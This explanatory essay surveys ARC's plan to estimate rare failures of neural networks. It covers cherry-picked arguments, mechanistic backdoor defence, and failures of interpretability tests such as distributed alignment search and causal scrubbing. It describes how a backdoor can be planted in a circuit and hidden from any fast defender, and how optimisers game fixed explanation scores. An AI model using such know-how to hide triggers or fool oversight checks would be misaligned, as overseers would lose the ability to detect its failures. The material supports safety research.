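Statisticians call a simpler version of this problem the optimizer's curse. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) explains that when someone picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, that estimate is too high on average. Suppose a search tries 100 arguments whose estimates have independent errors of the same size, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of failure. That estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. Someone who knew the number of attempts and the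 size of the errors could correct for this by adding 2.5 standard deviations to the estimate.

Developers run their own searches, so they could record what each search tried and discarded, but the record would be hard to interpret. Gradient descent adjusts one argument many thousands of times rather than trying 100 separate arguments, and the errors along the way are far from independent. To correct for this, an estimator would need to calculate how likely the search was to produce this argument if the network were safe and if it were not, which seems at least as hard as the original problem.

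### Rewarding accuracy instead of direction

The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is to re-evaluate the chosen option on data that was not used to choose it, although this can err in the opposite direction. A deterministic estimator always returns the same estimate for the same problem, so the new data must consist of new problems. The matching sampling principle follows this approach because ARC fixes the argument first and then averages the estimator's squared error over random contexts.

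The search can improve this score without the true answers by comparing each estimate with the output of a single random run. The expected squared difference is the estimator's squared error plus the variance of the output, and the argument doesn't affect the variance.

Such a score can be applied to the ten variables with 23 covariances of +0.1 and 22 of −0.1. Each random question flips the signs of some of the variables and asks for the variance of the new sum. Each pair missing from the list then adds 0.04 to the average squared error, whatever the sign of its covariance.

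| Pairs on the list | Average squared error on random questions | Error on the original sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 0.2 |
| The 22 negative pairs | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| 22 pairs chosen at random | 0.92 | typically about 0.7 |

This score gives a finder no incentive to prefer negative pairs, but it doesn't penalise a cherry-picked list either. The two lists of 22 have the same score, although one is far more misleading about the original sum. Even a tiny additional reward for a low estimate would make the finder favour the 22 negative pairs. It could also select them by accident if negative pairs were easier to find.

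The remedy also shares the score's weakness on rare failures, such as misbehaviour behind a 60-bit trigger that random questions almost never contain.

### Whether the estimator should check the argument

ARC gives two reasons why the estimator need not verify the statements about the network in an argument, at least when the argument-finder observes training. First, the matching sampling principle already implies accuracy on average over training runs, so verification would add nothing to the guarantee. Second, some true statements, such as that training kept an unlucky setting of the weights, have no short proof, so the estimator must accept them without verification.

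Doing without such trust can require much more computation, as ARC's example of a network that behaves like a table of coin flips shows. Each setting of the network's $|\theta|$ bits gives a different table. Someone who searched all $2^{|\theta|}$ settings could find one whose average output is about $\sqrt{1.4\,|\theta|}$ standard deviations from one half, which is nearly 1,200 standard deviations for a million bits. If the argument may state the size of this bias, the estimator can use the figure at once. Otherwise it may need about $1.4\,|\theta|$ times as many runs as sampling to be equally accurate. With a million bits, the estimator could need 14 billion runs where sampling takes 10,000.

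ARC's first reason depends on which argument-finder the guarantee covers. Under the principle, every training algorithm has some finder that gives accurate estimates on average. If someone proved this for a particular finder, the estimator could safely rely on that finder. But a finder trained by gradient descent has no such proof, only a record of how accurate its estimates were in earlier training runs. The accuracy result in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* doesn't help, because it covers untrained networks and involves no finder.

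Even a proven limit on the average squared error allows a large error in a single training run. The squared error could be zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 times the permitted average in the other. A company that trains one very large model cares about the error in its own run rather than the average across runs.

ARC's second reason is more worrying when the finder is optimised. An estimator that accepts unprovable statements about bad luck must also accept them about good luck. A finder rewarded for low estimates of failure could output a claim that the network happens to fail far less often than its structure suggests, and the estimator couldn't distinguish this claim from an accurate one. ARC's argument therefore seems sound only if the finder's reward depends on the estimate's accuracy and not on whether it is high or low.

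That condition would still be needed with verification. Multiplying the running time by $|\theta|$ to verify the argument would protect against false statements, but not against a biased selection of true ones. Sparse covariance propagation calculates every listed covariance itself, so it doesn't rely on any claims in the argument, yet the 22 negative pairs still bias its estimate.

### Requiring unpredictable errors

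Another approach is to place a condition on the estimator itself. Bayesian reasoners can't predict the direction in which new information will move their estimates, because if they could, they would already have moved them. By analogy, ARC proposes that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors:

$$G\big(Y-G(Y\mid\pi)\,\big|\,\pi\big)=0.$$

The inner $G$ is the estimate of $Y$, and the outer $G$ uses the same argument to estimate the error in that estimate. This condition alone rules out very little. If the estimator is linear, the left-hand side equals $G(Y\mid\pi)-G(G(Y\mid\pi)\mid\pi)$, so the condition requires only that the estimator estimate its own output correctly.

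In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues study two stronger conditions. Iterated estimation compares a set of arguments $\Pi$ with a smaller set $\Pi'$ contained in it:

$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\,\big|\,\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$

In the sum of twenty digits, the proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate from 90 to 90.5. Given only that proof, the estimator's estimate of its own output after the next proof should also be 90.5. An estimator that counted every proved digit one too high would fail this test, because with no proofs it would return 90 but estimate its output after one proof as 91.

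Error orthogonality also brings in estimates of other quantities $X$. For any $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ contained in $\Pi$,

$$G\big((Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\,\big|\,\Pi_2\big)=0.$$

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$ would improve the estimate of $Y$, so the estimator should have done that already.

Both conditions are hard to use because they apply the estimator to its own output. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form $G(Y\mid\Pi)$ and returning $G(Y\mid\Pi')$, without reasoning any better about anything else. Even the simplest consequences of either condition involve the estimator's own code, so they are little help to people still trying to write that code.

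Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer $G$ with a real average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\,X\big]=0.$$

For example, let $Y=2c_1+3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The estimate $3c_2$ is right on average, so it passes with $X=1$. It fails with $X=c_1$, because its error is $2c_1$ and the average of $2c_1\cdot c_1$ is 2.

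This version had difficulty with two test problems. One was estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables, which is a sum over all the ways of pairing them up. If two arguments each give part of that sum, combining them by exact linear regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. An approximate combination is feasible if the parts don't overlap too much.

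The other problem involved the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row and column. Regression combines three simple estimates of the permanent accurately, but can return a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries, such as a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A more natural combination avoids negative answers but isn't accurate in the required sense. Christiano and colleagues also thought the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ was arbitrary. They rejected accuracy as a definition and left open how to formalise unpredictable errors.

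None of the conditions that use a nested $G$ would detect the argument-finder that submits 1,000 positive terms from the sum of 10,000 signs. The estimator estimates that the other 9,000 add up to 0, so it predicts no error, and iterated estimation and error orthogonality also hold. The bias comes from how the finder chose the terms, and neither the inner nor the outer $G$ has information about that.

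The rejected version could detect this kind of selection. In that version, an argument is a program that runs on each problem, and the estimator receives the full record of the run. If the program computes 2,000 terms and highlights the positive ones, the record still contains the 1,000 or so negative ones. An estimator that ignored them would have an average error of about −1,000 over random sums, and would fail with $X=1$. But this works only if the estimator receives everything the finder computed, which an estimator would also need in order to allow for selection.

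Christiano and colleagues list cherry-picking as a separate unsolved problem. If an argument computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones, they are unsure whether the estimator should detect the omission or return the sum of the positive terms. If it returns that sum, they would want a quality measure that rates the argument as poor. They suggest surprise accounting, which could help a search find better arguments, but they concede that it would not prevent cherry-picked ones from misleading the estimator. Surprise accounting also needs a known fact to explain, and nobody knows in advance how often a network will fail in a way it has never failed before.

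## Finding the arguments after training or alongside it

A search for arguments can start after a network is trained, or it can run while gradient descent is still changing the weights. Searching afterward is simpler because the network no longer changes. But ARC plans to search during training, because cryptography suggests that a finished network's workings could be impossible for any fast algorithm to find.

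### What a finished network can hide

An indistinguishability obfuscator is a fast program that scrambles a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no fast algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Cryptographers constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions. Someone could also scramble a neural network this way, so ARC concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

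Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ that outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
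4. A defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, $f$ and $f^*$ would be interchangeable and no defence would work.

A defender with unlimited time can learn a new function from samples of the one it received and check whether the two agree on the given input. Because $f$ and $f^*$ rarely differ, the samples nearly always match $f$. Repeating this and taking a majority vote gives an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the error is on the order of one in a million. The defence is fast if a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples.

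Some defences need no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender can run the tree once on the given input and raise an alarm if the leaf is unusually deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon=2^{-60}$. If the trigger reaches depth $d$ in $f$ and $d^*$ in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that shares those $d+d^*$ bits with the trigger. So $d+d^*$ must be at least 60, and one of the depths must be at least 30. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in $f$, so the deep leaf is almost always in $f^*$.

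Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. It is hard to apply to logical formulas, where a defender might look for a gate whose inputs form a rare pattern. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every pattern at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is almost never active, but the defender has to know which rewrite to use.

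Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, the paper proves that a fast defender can do barely better than guessing on general circuits of polynomial size. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key $K$. To insert the backdoor, the attacker replaces $K$ with a "punctured" key that works everywhere except at $x^*$ and gives no usable information about the output there. The attacker then writes in the wrong output at $x^*$ and obfuscates the circuit.

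Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network might be unreadable in some less formal way. But the estimator's task is harder than the defender's, because the estimator isn't given the trigger. The paper gives the defender an input because Goldwasser and others had already shown how to plant backdoors that can't be detected without one.

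Anyone who had $K$ could easily detect the backdoor by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the network's output. The paper gives this as its reason to hope that access to training would help, since someone who watches a network being built may see information that is impossible to recover later.

### Small changes to the network and to the argument

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, makes the case for searching during training. It starts from the idea that a good argument might need no more parameters than the network it explains. How much this helps depends on how the search for the network works.

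Exhaustive search is the easy case. If a network's weights take $N$ bits, trying every network takes up to $2^N$ attempts. If some good argument also fits in $N$ bits, trying every argument takes at most $2^N$ more. In the worst case, searching for both takes about twice as long as searching for the network alone, provided that scoring an argument takes about as long as testing a network.

Local search makes random changes to a network and keeps those that improve it. If the argument is updated alongside this search, its total length matters less than how much it has to change at each step. Suppose each improvement to the network takes 20 bits to specify, so the search finds one after about a million attempts. If 20 bits are also enough to update the argument, finding the update takes about a million more attempts. Over 1,000 steps, each search makes about a billion attempts. An argument-finder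 that started only after training might have to find all 20,000 bits at once, with $2^{20{,}000}$ possibilities, unless it found its own series of small improvements. But if each update to the argument took 40 bits, every step would need about a trillion attempts.

This reasoning also requires a good argument to start from. At initialisation, the empty argument is enough, at least for wide random MLPs. The estimator for those networks tracks low-order departures from a Gaussian distribution, but training can make particular high-order departures important. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that the argument could list which high-order departures to track, and that it could change slightly with every gradient step. ARC has not yet found the rule for these changes.

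For gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, Christiano says only that the case is "very plausible" if it holds for local search. Counting bits is no longer enough, because gradient descent calculates a direction of improvement for all the weights together instead of trying random changes until one works. The argument-finder also needs a useful direction, and it may not have one. In the example where an estimate depends on three listed pairs, the correct update is tiny, but the gradient at the empty list is zero.

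### Gliders and explanations longer than the rules

Christiano's post also gives a counterexample to its starting point. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

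Suppose a model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules, and reports the readings of two sensors 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were independent, one would fire exactly 100 steps after the other on 0.0001% of steps. The observed rate is 0.01%, a hundred times higher. Gliders explain this, since a glider takes 100 steps to travel 25 squares. A crude calculation of how often gliders form and arrive undisturbed gives 0.004%, which accounts for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

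The rules of the game might take 200 bits to write down, while some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, much larger than a glider. An argument describing that pattern would be longer than the model's rules. Gradient descent in step with training would not find the argument with little compute, because learning the rules involves fewer bits than describing the pattern.

The proposed solution is to find such patterns by running the game. Gliders produce a noticeable correlation only because the grid is large enough for them to form often. A specific glider, in one orientation and surrounded by dead cells, appears in about one starting position in 800,000. A search that simulates as many random cells as the model will therefore produce gliders about as often. Finding the argument takes no more computation than running the model, even though the argument can be longer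 than the rules.

This works for common behaviour but seems much weaker for the rare failures that ARC wants to predict. If a pattern forms once in a trillion runs, a search that uses only as much compute as one run will almost certainly miss it. The search would have to derive from the rules that such a pattern could form, which is still the hard part.

In 2022 Christiano had neither a strong argument that finding explanations is always feasible nor a convincing counterexample. He also raised the related problem of learning to tell good actions from bad ones when both look equally good on camera. If no efficient method could learn this even from perfectly labelled examples, that would be a bigger problem than explaining the model.

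### One extra training run

The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle turns this hope into a mathematical statement. A training algorithm $T$ takes a random seed $s$, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and returns the finished weights $\theta=T(s)$. The principle says that for every $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ that takes the same seed and returns an argument $\pi=E(s)$, with

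$$\mathrm{Time}(E)\le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)).$$

The principle's conditions on the estimator stay the same, except that the average error now covers random seeds as well as random contexts.

Because $E$ has the seed, it can follow every step of training. If finding the argument takes as long as finding the weights, the whole process takes twice as long as training alone. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The principle itself allows any constant multiple, but the difference between 1 and 50 would matter a great deal to a developer.

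This version avoids the problem of the obfuscated backdoor. If $T$ draws a key $K$, builds the backdoor and scrambles the result, then $E$ has access to both $K$ and the trigger and can include them in $\pi$. Gradient descent, however, produces no explicit key. It makes many small changes to all the weights, and the half-trained network may be as hard to interpret as the finished one. ARC hopes to add each new fact to the argument as the model learns it, for instance that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. To do that, $E$ must detect the fact in a small change to billions of numbers.

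Another question is what $E$ should explain early in training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi points out that language models probably spend most of their training compute learning to predict text, before anyone trains them for particular tasks. An argument built during that stage explains why the model predicts well, and it would then have to convert easily into an argument about why the model's later actions look safe. ARC's newer plan to describe everything the network has learned removes the need for capacity allocation inside the network, but every later question then depends on this single argument.

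### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

ARC has partly worked out one case in which training leaves something for the argument to describe. The network has $n_0$ inputs, a very wide layer of $n_1$ hidden neurons, and one output. Its first-layer weights $w_j$ stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights $v_j$ to match some target function. Before the final activation function, the output is

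$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x).$$

Tracking low-order cumulants can fail here because training may produce a $v$ for which the largest cumulants are high-order. ARC instead approximates $f$ by a high-degree polynomial and writes it in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. The first few are $x$, $x^2-1$ and $x^3-3x$. The degree-$d$ coefficients form a tensor, a $d$-dimensional table with $n_0^d$ entries, which ARC calls ש$_d$ (the Hebrew letter shin). These tensors serve as the argument $\pi$.

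With a single input, each tensor is one number. If $f(x)=ax+b(x^2-1)$, then the mean of $f$ is 0, its variance is $a^2+2b^2$, and its third cumulant is $6a^2b+8b^3$. Each term in the third cumulant contains a product of three coefficients. With more inputs, each such product becomes a sum over the entries of several linked tensors, called a tensor network. Adding up all the networks gives the cumulants of $f$, which give the average output after the final activation function.

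The tensors have to fit into an argument about as long as $v$. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tensors up to degree 5 contain about 111,000 numbers in total, so they fit easily. According to ARC, every tensor the estimator needs will fit as long as the estimator is competing with fewer than $n_1$ samples.

The stepwise case works especially well here because $f$ and its coefficients are linear in $v$. A small change to $v$ changes each tensor by a proportionally small amount, and the explainer can add that change to a running total. Doing this neuron by neuron would still be too slow, because updating the degree-5 tensor would take about $10^{11}$ multiplications per training step, compared with about $10^7$ for running the network. ARC's researchers nevertheless believe that they can learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent.

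ARC's researchers had not finished the other half of the problem, adding up the tensor networks. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can do this by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it must skip the networks that contribute almost nothing. One test is whether every tensor in a network has a large operator norm, meaning that it can greatly stretch some input. The calculation can move on to the next network as soon as it reaches a tensor that fails this test. In the 2026 discussion of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers said they had begun to study estimates for tensor networks as a separate problem.

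Even a complete solution would be only modest evidence for the wider plan. The explainer here calculates the tensors from a formula that people worked out in advance, so it doesn't have to search for an unknown kind of structure. The hidden neurons also stay random, so the network learns no new features. If training also changed the first layer, the tensors would no longer be linear in the weights, and small updates might be much harder to find.

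### Does every surprising fact have a reason?

All of this assumes that a good argument exists. ARC believes one does because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be threes, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. Chebyshev's bias is an apparent coincidence that turned out to be real. In a certain sense, primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4 are more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation, but when ARC wrote about it in 2025, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

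The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) restates the idea for circuits. A reversible circuit shuffles bit strings without ever sending two inputs to the same output. Take one with $3n$ wires, and say that it has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random shuffle each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing such an output. The chance that none does is therefore about

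$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, this is about $10^{-445}$. Circuits with property $P$ do exist, though. One flips every bit, so that any input ending in zeros produces an output ending in ones. This circuit has an obvious reason for its property, and ARC conjectures that every other such circuit has a reason too. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier $V(C,\pi)$ meets two conditions:

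- For every circuit $C$ with property $P$, some argument $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no argument makes $V$ accept.

The remaining 1% allows for arguments that are reasonable but wrong. Consider a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$. Whether an input ending in $n$ zeros violates property $P$ then depends only on its middle $n$ bits. Each of the $2^n$ settings of those bits has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of violating $P$, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. A verifier that accepts this structure as a reason to believe $P$ will also accept the 63% of such circuits that lack it. If the conjecture allowed no mistakes, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

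ARC tried simpler versions first. One used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could recognise nearly all of those without an argument by testing a few random inputs. Property $P$ is harder to test because finding an input that breaks it can take about $2^n$ attempts.

Other researchers have since worked on parts of the conjecture. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025), by Gay and colleagues, proves that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent, which supports the claim that property $P$ is rare. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, together with one further assumption, implies an arbitrarily stronger one.

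In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a neural network version of the conjecture. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that the outputs of a very wide and deep random network become independent exactly when the activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and averages to zero on a standard normal input. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, but ReLU minus that constant does.

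If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives a correlation of 0.74 after three layers of ordinary ReLU, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. With the shifted ReLU, it falls to 0.29 after three layers and continues towards 0. For these networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a different rare property, that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. The result applies to idealised networks whose width grows exponentially with their depth.

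According to Dunbar and Aaronson, an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, unexplainable circuits could be common, and people should expect some inside AI models. ARC says a disproof might lead it to change research direction.

The conjecture could be true without helping anyone find an argument. It is compatible with obfuscation, for example, because $\pi$ could contain a secret key that no fast algorithm can recover from the finished circuit. It also doesn't cover how training produces a network, so ARC still needs the stepwise case for that.

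### The missing worked example

Matolcsi finds the no-coincidence principle dubious, though not absurd. ARC's informal evidence is that its researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a short heuristic explanation. That sample seems biased in the principle's favour, since a fact is more likely to become famous if somebody has made sense of it. Trained networks weren't selected in this way.

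Even small networks are hard to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers studied three of them closely and fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

ARC also hasn't settled what an argument about a trained network should look like. Its leading idea is to describe the weights by a shorter program, but *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concedes that this probably doesn't work as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator may then need a short description of the function's output instead of the weights. ARC suspects that watching a network's training is related to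 having a short program that would produce the same network, but it doesn't fully understand how.

ARC admits that it has no non-trivial, fully understood example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and all these difficulties trace back to that gap. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that good toy examples would be a major advance and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

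## What searches find when a fixed test scores explanations of a network

ARC still lacks a worked example, but interpretability researchers have run a simpler version of its experiment for years. They propose an explanation of how a network does a task, score it with a fixed test, and often let an optimiser adjust the explanation to raise its score. Strong optimisers have found wrong explanations that pass the test, including some for networks that couldn't do the task at all.

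### Swapping part of one computation into another

Suppose a network reads four objects, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and must output yes if the first two and the last two both match or both differ. One algorithm checks whether $x_1=x_2$, then whether $x_3=x_4$, and then whether those two answers agree. A network can give the right answers without using this algorithm.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses swaps to test whether a network implements the algorithm. It runs the network on a base input where both pairs match, so the right answer is yes, and on a source input where $x_1\neq x_2$. It then copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly stores "$x_1=x_2$" from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. The same change in the algorithm changes its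 answer to no, so the network should also output no. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that every possible swap has the same effect in both.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so DAS first has to locate it. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, DAS learns an invertible map that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates. Each of the algorithm's variables is assigned some of these coordinates, and the rest hold whatever doesn't affect the behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts the map to raise the score. The original maps were rotations, and researchers chose by hand how many coordinates each variable got. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that number learnable.

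In the hybrid design's terms, the map is the argument, the swap test is the fixed rule, and gradient descent is the argument-finder. Even the first results, from 2023, showed that an explanation can score perfectly and still miss finer structure. The experiments found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but on closer inspection the matched representation broke down into separate representations of the individual words.

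### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The swap test does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect score. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, and that every layer has some hidden state leading to each possible output.

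The map in the proof stores the whole input in every coordinate, which is possible because a single real number can hold any amount of information. After a swap, some coordinates identify the source input and the others identify the base input. No ordinary run of the network produces such a mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused hidden state. The proof uses a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the algorithm's computation and the network only reads out the result.

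This proof doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the matching task with over 99% accuracy. Their flexible map was a reversible neural network, which they trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 others. With rotations, the score dropped substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network keeps its two comparisons. With a ten-layer flexible map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. On a copy of the network with random, untrained weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

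The search failed on another algorithm, which copies $x_1$ and does all the comparing at the end. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When trained on 1,000 swaps, the flexible map could fit them with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on the full 1.28 million, it never passed 55% even on those training swaps. It was probably too small to express the map in the proof.

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

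The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learn this task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn it around training step 3,000. Yet an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, and the untrained small models gave perfect scores too. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. However, the search found no match in one of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that started from different random seeds.

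### A false explanation from a linear map

One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also produce false explanations.

Suppose, for example, that part of a language model's hidden state consists of two numbers, $g$ and $s$. The number $g$ is $-1$ if the subject of the sentence is a man and $+1$ if it is a woman. Positive values of $s$ make the verb "is", and negative values make it "are". The model never uses $g$ to choose the verb, so "the man" and "the woman" both produce $s=1$.

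The state can also be written with the coordinates $u=g$ and $v=g+s$. A sentence about a man has $u=-1$ and $v=0$. Copying $u=+1$ from a sentence about a woman leaves $v$ at 0, so converting back gives $s=v-u=-1$, and the model writes "are". The coordinate $v$ combines a direction that only records gender with one that only steers the output, so the swap test wrongly suggests that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

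Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps that found this false rule in the model Pythia-1b. Nobody would have proposed the rule seriously, but their other main example, taken from an interpretability benchmark, was the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers using a "carry the one" variable. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gives 91 for 27 + 64. If it uses such a variable, copying in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81.

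Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on just two coordinates could. To test whether the model used those two coordinates, the researchers removed them. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% on average after removing two random directions. If the model had needed the coordinates for carrying, many more sums should have gone wrong. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model didn't need them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under such interventions doesn't establish where a network represents a variable.

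### Resampling whatever a hypothesis calls irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) has closer ties to ARC, whose work it drew on. It treated explanations as defeasible and expressed the hope that an optimiser might one day search for explanations that no person needed to understand.

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis specifies what each important part of a network computes, and anything it leaves out counts as irrelevant. Suppose a network takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and a final part checks whether either answer is yes. If this is right, A should do the same thing on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because both start with a number above 3. A researcher could swap A's activations between those inputs without hurting the network's performance. Activations that depend only on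 the third number could come from a random input.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of replacement the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains, where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance after shuffling the correct answers.

The test is demanding. Redwood applied it to a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial accounts of the network recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but the combined, more specific account recovered only 72%. Redwood also tested accounts of induction heads in another small model. These heads help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The simple textbook account recovered 35%, and a more complicated one recovered 86%.

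One of the researchers later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", since a score of 50% could mean an explanation is mostly right or basically wrong. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the post, partly because of these results.

### Errors that cancel out

A high score can mislead too, because causal scrubbing usually compares average performance. The post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example with two input bits, where the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half the inputs. To test the false hypothesis that only the second bit matters, causal scrubbing replaces the first bit at random, which makes the model's output random. The model is still wrong half the time, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

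This can also happen to a model that does much better than chance. Suppose a model adds up four numbers, the last of which is always $+1$ or $-1$, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Replacing that number at random removes the error a quarter of the time, doubles it to 4 a quarter of the time, and leaves it at 2 otherwise. The average error is

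$$\tfrac14\cdot0+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot2=2,$$

exactly as before.

Comparing the errors input by input reveals the problem. They differ by 0.5 on average in the example with two bits and by 1 in the sum. However, this stricter score also penalises an explanation for leaving out random noise that doesn't affect average performance. ARC's estimators are meant to predict averages, so they would often need to leave out such noise.

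Redwood describes a form of cancellation that a search could easily exploit. A network may have one part that follows a rule of thumb and another that suppresses it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing part only reduces performance. A hypothesis that leaves it out can therefore make the rule look more effective than it is and hide the contributions of other parts. A search rewarded for recovered performance has a reason to cherry-pick in this way.

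As a remedy, Redwood's researchers proposed an adversary that adds to a hypothesis whichever detail changes its score most. They thought this was fairly likely to work. But Christiano and colleagues describe sums where two opposing argument-finders still drive the estimate far from the truth, which is a reason to be less confident.

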